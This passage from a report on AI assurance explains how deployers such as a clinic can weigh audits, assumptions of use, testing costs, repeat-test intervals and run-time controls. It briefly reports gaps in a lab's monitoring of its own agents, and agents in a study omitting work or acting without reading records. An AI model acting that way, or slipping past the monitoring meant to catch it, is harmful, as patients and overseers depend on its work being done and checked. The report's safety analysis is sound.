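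Outside evaluation has grown since then. Evaluators with deep access can find problems that no customer could. For example, in October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents after a three-week review on site, though OpenAI redacted large parts of the report, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026). The Illinois audit requirement does not start until 2028, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

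Doing more audits won't necessarily make them reliable. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Two recent disputes show how much control the companies keep. OpenAI and Anthropic sought a say over what outside auditors publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises a Reuters report. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Then in December, Apollo Research complained about a programme in which six of its evaluators were to spend four months inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Accused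 of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation.

An auditor that wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and they call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without relying on those companies. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more auditing, although the proposal would also put stricter rules on their employers.

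A deployer should therefore read an audit report before relying on it. Besides the questions it would ask about any outside test, it needs to know what level of assurance the audit provides and what the audit didn't cover. People have long mistaken a clean financial audit for a guarantee against fraud, and a clinic could make the same mistake if a salesperson told it that a model was "independently audited".

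### How carmakers and cloud customers divide the work

The car industry has dealt with a similar division of knowledge. A chip company may design a processor for braking systems before it knows which car will contain it, so it can't test the finished brakes. ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for electronic systems, lets the company develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The company makes assumptions about the car, designs and tests the chip based on them, and gives its customers a list of these "assumptions of use". For example, it might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes.

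The company that builds the braking system has to confirm that each of the chip supplier's assumptions holds for its system. If one doesn't, it has to change its design or get the chip reassessed before it can rely on the supplier's safety work. It doesn't normally repeat all the supplier's tests. Checking the assumptions takes less work and requires knowledge that the supplier doesn't have.

Cloud companies use a similar list. Many hire an independent accountant to assess their security and write a SOC 2 report. The report includes "complementary user entity controls", which are tasks the customer has to do for the cloud company's protections to work. For instance, the cloud company may encrypt stored files and guard its data centres, while each customer has to close the accounts of employees who leave. One audit can serve thousands of customers, each of which checks only its own tasks.

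SOC 2 reports have limits that would matter for AI too. A "Type 2" report covers how well the controls worked over a past period, often six to twelve months, so the customer has less assurance about the weeks since. The report may also leave out the cloud company's own suppliers. If the clinic bought a finished assistant from a software company, a report on that company might leave out the model provider, and the clinic would need separate evidence about the model.

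### What an AI version would contain

Some AI documents already contain conditions of this kind. For example, the five-image limit on Meta's tests of Llama 4 is effectively an assumption of use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should specify the model version, the safety configuration, how customers access the model, and which changes require a new evaluation.

A fuller version would attach such conditions to each important result. For a refusal rate on messages about self-harm, the list might look like this:

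| The result assumes that | The clinic confirms that | If this is false, the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests go to a named version through the provider's own API | Its logs show that version and route | Tests through the route it uses |
| Certain filters are on, at stated thresholds | Its code sets those thresholds | Changes the settings or tests without them |
| Nobody has fine-tuned or compressed the model | It uses the model as supplied | Measures refusals again |
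| Messages are in the languages listed | Its patients write in those languages | Tests the missing languages |
| The model receives no outside documents | It adds none | Tests with its leaflets |
| Flagged requests go to a named fallback model | Its app uses the same fallback | Tests its own fallback |

The clinic would see at once that it fails the condition about documents, because its assistant reads leaflets. If it has Tamil-speaking patients and the provider tested only English and French, it also fails the condition about languages. It would then know to spend its limited testing time on the conditions it fails.

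The provider could also supply a short acceptance test, like the one American laboratories run on a new blood test. The clinic might receive 50 requests, of which the filter should block about 95%. If the filter blocked fewer than 43, the clinic would have good reason to suspect its settings, since a correctly configured filter would do that less than 1% of the time. The provider would have to keep these requests out of the model's training and replace them regularly, because a model or filter that had learned them would pass even if it failed on other requests.

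The conditions need to be specific. A condition such as "the customer must ensure that all outputs are suitable" would leave the entire job to the clinic, as the standard contracts already do. The provider would also have to take responsibility for its result when the customer meets the conditions. Otherwise, the list would put duties on deployers alone, which can backfire in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

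Even a good list of conditions would be less complete for a language model than for a chip. Engineers understand fairly well which conditions affect a processor, but nobody can yet list everything that affects whether a model refuses a request, or predict which models will become less safe when given harmless documents. A clinic that met every condition on the list could skip most tests of the model alone, but it would still have to test the finished assistant on its patients' messages.

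## When is re-checking worth its cost?

A clinic could spend anywhere from an afternoon reading the system card to a year having experts attack its assistant. How much testing is worthwhile depends on how likely the provider's claim is to fail in the clinic's application, how much harm a failure would cause, and how much of that harm a test would prevent. Rough estimates of these are often good enough.

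### The basic sum

A test is worth running when

p × L × s > c

where p is the chance that the claim fails in this application, L is the loss if it does, s is the share of that loss the test would prevent, and c is what the test costs. The amounts in the examples are illustrative, except where a named source gives them.

Suppose the clinic estimates a 10% chance that the provider's claim about emergencies fails once the clinic adds its own instructions and leaflets. A failure would cost $2 million, mostly in harm to patients. A good test would find 80% of such failures, and fixing them would avoid three-quarters of the loss, so testing would prevent 60% of the expected loss. The test is therefore worth 10% × $2 million × 60% = $120,000. The clinic might spend $35,000 on staff time (200 hours for clinicians and 150 for an engineer, all at $100 an hour) and $5,000 on running the cases. That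 total of $40,000 is less than the test is worth, so the clinic should run it.

A company that uses the same model to draft marketing copy has much less to lose. If it could lose $20,000, the test is worth 10% × $20,000 × 60% = $1,200, so the company should skip the test if it costs $5,000.

The clinic can easily overestimate how much of the loss its test will prevent. If it reuses the provider's published test prompts, or if its grader misses the same errors as the assistant, the test will mostly look for failures that the provider has already fixed. A test that prevents only 20% of the loss is worth $40,000 to the clinic, which just covers the cost of the test.

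A deployer should also compare each test with the next cheaper one. Suppose a small test of a few dozen well-chosen messages costs $2,000 and prevents 30% of the loss, or $60,000. If the full test prevents another 30%, it is worth the extra $38,000. But if the small test already prevents 45%, the full test adds only $30,000 of protection, which is less than the extra $38,000 it costs.

Stanford Health Care also decides in stages whether to adopt an AI tool. It first estimates the tool's usefulness, finances and ethical problems, before planning its deployment (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024, *Standing on FURM ground*). Of the first six tools it assessed this way, two moved on to planning and implementation.

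Even if a test is worth its cost, the product may not be worth deploying. The clinic's full test still leaves an expected loss of $80,000, so the assistant is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed $80,000 plus the cost of the test.

### How often to repeat a test

Repeating a test is cheaper than running it the first time because the clinic already has the cases. Suppose each repeat costs c, harmful changes occur λ times a month on average, and each change causes a loss of ℓ per month until someone notices it.

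If the clinic tests every T months, it spends c/T a month on testing. A change can arrive at any point between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, a step that the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also uses. Unnoticed changes therefore cost λℓT/2 a month, and

total monthly cost = c/T + λℓT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when its derivative, −c/T² + λℓ/2, equals zero, which gives

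T = √(2c/λℓ)

If a test costs $2,000, harmful changes occur on average 0.1 times a month, and each month that one goes unnoticed costs $40,000, the best interval between tests is T = √(4,000/4,000), or one month. Testing and unnoticed failures then cost $2,000 a month each, or $4,000 in total. With a test every six months, the total would be about $12,300 a month.

The formula comes from research on inspecting machines. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, give it as a number of inspections per unit of time, √(λℓ/2c), which is one divided by T. It rests on several assumptions:

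- **Only a test reveals a failure.** In practice, patients' complaints reveal some, so the clinic can wait a little longer.
- **The test is instant and never misses a failure.** Kaio and Osaki also treat imperfect inspections. If each test misses a failure with probability b, the best interval shrinks by a factor of √((1 − b)/(1 + b)). A test that misses half of all failures should run about every two and a half weeks. This works only if each repeat has a fresh chance of finding the failure. If none of the clinic's cases touch the changed behaviour, running them more often won't help.
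- **Changes arrive at a steady rate and seldom overlap.** Nobody knows this rate for AI models.
- **The loss grows steadily over time.** This fits a trickle of bad advice better than a single deleted database.

The interval doesn't have to be exact. If the clinic tests twice as often as it should, or half as often, its total cost rises from $4,000 to $5,000 a month. Kaio and Osaki compared the best schedule with three approximate ones for a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The expected costs were all within half a percent of one another, so Kaio and Osaki recommend whichever schedule is easiest to use.

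### Events that call for a test at once

The monthly test is meant to catch changes that the clinic doesn't know about. When the clinic learns of a change, it can compare the cost of testing now with the cost of waiting. If the next test is two weeks away, a harmful change would do about $20,000 of damage in the meantime, so an immediate $2,000 test is worthwhile if the chance that the change did harm is above 10%. If the next test is a month away, the threshold falls to 5%.

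These events could easily pass that mark:

- a new model, version or fallback, or a served-model field that no longer matches the request;
- a new host or API, or a change in how the host compresses the model;
- new instructions, documents, tools or fine-tuning;
- a notice that the provider has changed a filter or its default setting;
- users in a new language or age group, or wider permissions for the assistant;
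- a serious complaint, an unusual number of refusals, or a published attack that works on the same model.

A corrected phone number in one leaflet wouldn't pass it, and a handful of cases would be enough.

Technology managers give similar advice. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) covers seven leaders' concerns for 2027, including model changes and the permissions companies give agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers have had trouble with upgrades because newer models can break an agent's workflow. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one. A clinic could do the same while it tests, if the old model is still available.

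### Four deployers

| Deployer | What the test is worth | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic's assistant | 10% × $2,000,000 × 60% = $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Marketing tool | 10% × $20,000 × 60% = $1,200 | $5,000 |
| Children's tutor | 20% × $1,000,000 × 50% = $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent that changes company records | 20% × $1,000,000 × 30% = $60,000 | $25,000 |

**The clinic** should test the whole assistant before launch, repeat the test about once a month, and have staff read some real conversations. Many hospitals are in a similar position. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 32% of US hospitals had a chatbot for patients in 2025, and that 83% of those got it only from sources other than the company that supplies their health-records system.

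The marketing company can read the system card, try about twenty awkward prompts, and have an employee read all copy before publishing it. The employee's review replaces most of the testing. If the company starts publishing automatically or advertising medicines, its possible loss could rise to $500,000. The $5,000 test would then be worth $30,000.

**The children's tutor** is more likely to fail because children write differently from the adults in most tests, and because the provider's age protections may not be switched on in the tutor's version of the model. Children may also not recognise or report a harmful answer, so the company can't rely on complaints. It should test long conversations as well as single questions, cover subjects such as self-harm and sexual content, and check that alerts reach an adult. Such testing seems to be rare. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot*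 (2026) covers a report that put the share of education organisations doing red-teaming at 6% and called for making it mandatory before launch.

**The records agent** can do damage without producing any offensive text. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes a test of ten models on invented public-service tasks. The main problems were omitted work and documents that contradicted the records. Agents given discretion read the files but didn't act, while agents given instructions acted without reading them. A refusal test would catch neither problem. The company should run the agent on realistic copies of its records and compare the results with what the records ought to contain. Copies of live records are as sensitive as the originals, so the researchers made up their own.

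A general test and a specialised one ranked the ten models in much the same order by how much work each model produced. But the general test couldn't show whether a model reads the records before acting, so the researchers advise buyers to test an agent in the environment where it will work.

### When a run-time control is better than more testing

The company with the records agent has an expected loss of $200,000 (20% of $1 million). Its $25,000 test would reduce this by $60,000. Suppose it could instead spend $30,000 to limit which records the agent can open, require a person to approve deletions, and make every change reversible. If these controls prevent 80% of the expected loss, they would reduce it by $160,000.

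Only $40,000 of expected loss would then remain. The same test would prevent 30% of that, or $12,000, and would no longer be worth its cost. The company should build the controls first, then run a smaller test aimed at problems the controls can't stop, such as work the agent leaves out.

Controls are most useful when software can recognise the harmful action and the damage would be hard to undo. They can also protect against failures too rare for any affordable test to find, and they keep working when the provider changes the model. But no permission setting can separate good advice about tablets from bad, so the clinic still has to test what its assistant tells patients.

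A control also reduces how often a deployer needs to test. If it cuts the monthly loss from an unnoticed change from $40,000 to $10,000, the best interval between tests doubles to two months. The total cost of tests and unnoticed changes falls from $4,000 a month to $2,000, so the control is worth up to $2,000 a month.

Developers already rely heavily on such limits. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 agents that were in use or on trial in 2025. Some agents could only read data, some worked in a sandbox, and some had the same access rights as the person using them. In the survey, 68% of agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene.

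Companies may be getting more cautious about removing that person. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month could partly reflect a change in who answered. Human approval can also fail, because a person who approves hundreds of correct changes a day may stop reading them.

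### What deployers do now

Most companies check their AI products in some way, but few have tests designed for AI. HFS Research (2026) surveyed 101 managers at large companies about how they validate AI in use:

| Method | Share of companies |
| --- | --- |
| General automation frameworks, not built for AI | 61% |
| User feedback and incident reports | 49% |
| Occasional red-teaming | 26% |
| A dedicated AI validation platform | 24% |
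| Outside audit or assessment | 14% |
| None | 3% |

According to Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026), which covers the same study, 37% of companies using AI had nobody clearly responsible for its quality. HFS did the study with QualiZeal, the sponsor, which sells testing and so benefits from alarming figures.

Independent interviews are consistent with this. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Developers interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) often changed a prompt, looked at a handful of answers and moved on, because formal testing was expensive. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), practitioners describe automated metrics as often "bordering on useless". Reading a few answers is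 reasonable for marketing copy, but it leaves a clinic with no tests to run again next month.

Hospitals have more experience of local testing, but they do it unevenly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) asked about three checks on predictive models: accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch. Among hospitals that used such models in 2024, 47% did all three for most of their models, and 33% did none of them for most. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that nearly all health systems now examine a tool before launch but are less clear about who checks it 18 months later. Those later checks are a poor place to save money, because repeating a test costs less than running it the first time.

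Some deployers skip even quick checks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 downloadable models that a public database lists as unsafe, for example because loading one could run malicious code. More than 5,000 open-source projects, some of which may be abandoned experiments, still referred to at least one of these models. The study found no sign of a check on a model's origin in any common pattern of use. Looking up a model's name takes minutes, so the check would be worthwhile even for the marketing company.

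There is much less evidence on what re-verification costs. Two of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues spent months collecting and labelling test data. *Paying for clinical AI* mentions a health system that needed ten people to support a note-taking tool for 2,400 clinicians, though their work also included training and technical help. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* also treats monitoring as a permanent staffing need. The consultancy Kroll found that companies spend an average of 13% of their AI budgets on testing models or using AI to test security. At that rate, a clinic would need an AI budget of about $300,000 to pay for a $40,000 test.

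### What if the figures are guesses?

Nobody can tell the clinic that its chance of failure is 10%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 recorded AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but these counts don't help much because they aren't failure rates.

The clinic can instead calculate the value of p at which its test breaks even, which is c ÷ (L × s) = $40,000 ÷ $1.2 million, or 3.3%. It then only has to decide whether p is above about one in 30. Documents made eight of eleven models sharply less safe in Bloomberg's experiment, so a clinic that adds leaflets would find it hard to argue that p is lower. The marketing tool's test breaks even at 42%, which is implausibly high. If p seems close to the break-even value, a small test is a good way to improve the estimate.

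A wrong guess matters even less when setting the repeat interval. If the true rate of harmful changes is four times the clinic's guess, the clinic will test half as often as it should, and its expected cost will be 25% higher than necessary. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst possible expected cost when the chance of failure is unknown.

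Guessing the loss is riskier because one rare disaster can account for most of it. A failure that would bankrupt the clinic warrants more precaution than its average cost suggests. The person who wants to launch the product also has a reason to guess low, so someone else should write down the estimates.

### When other people bear the loss

The calculation gives the right answer only if L includes everyone's losses. Suppose the clinic would bear $500,000 of the $2 million loss and its patients the rest. If the clinic counted only its own share, it would value the test at $30,000 and decide not to spend $40,000 on it, leaving its patients without protection worth $90,000 to them.

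Liability narrows this gap by moving more of the loss to the clinic, but some injured patients never sue and some harms bring no compensation. This is a good reason for the law to require testing regardless of the result of the calculation. A clinic that objects to putting a price on injuries can first set the highest rate of mishandled emergencies it will accept, then use the calculation only to find the cheapest way to stay within that limit.

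### When a small firm can't pay

A practice with two doctors might agree that a $40,000 test is worth $120,000 and still be unable to afford it. If twenty practices use the same assistant, each could pay $2,000 towards a shared test, then try a few dozen messages on the assistant using its own leaflets.

The practice could also reduce the damage a failure would do. If the assistant only booked appointments and passed every mention of a symptom to staff, the possible loss might be $100,000 instead of $2 million. With the same 10% chance of failure, even a perfect test would be worth only $10,000, and a small test would probably be enough. The practice would first have to check that the assistant really does pass those messages on. If it can't afford that check, it can use an ordinary web form for bookings.
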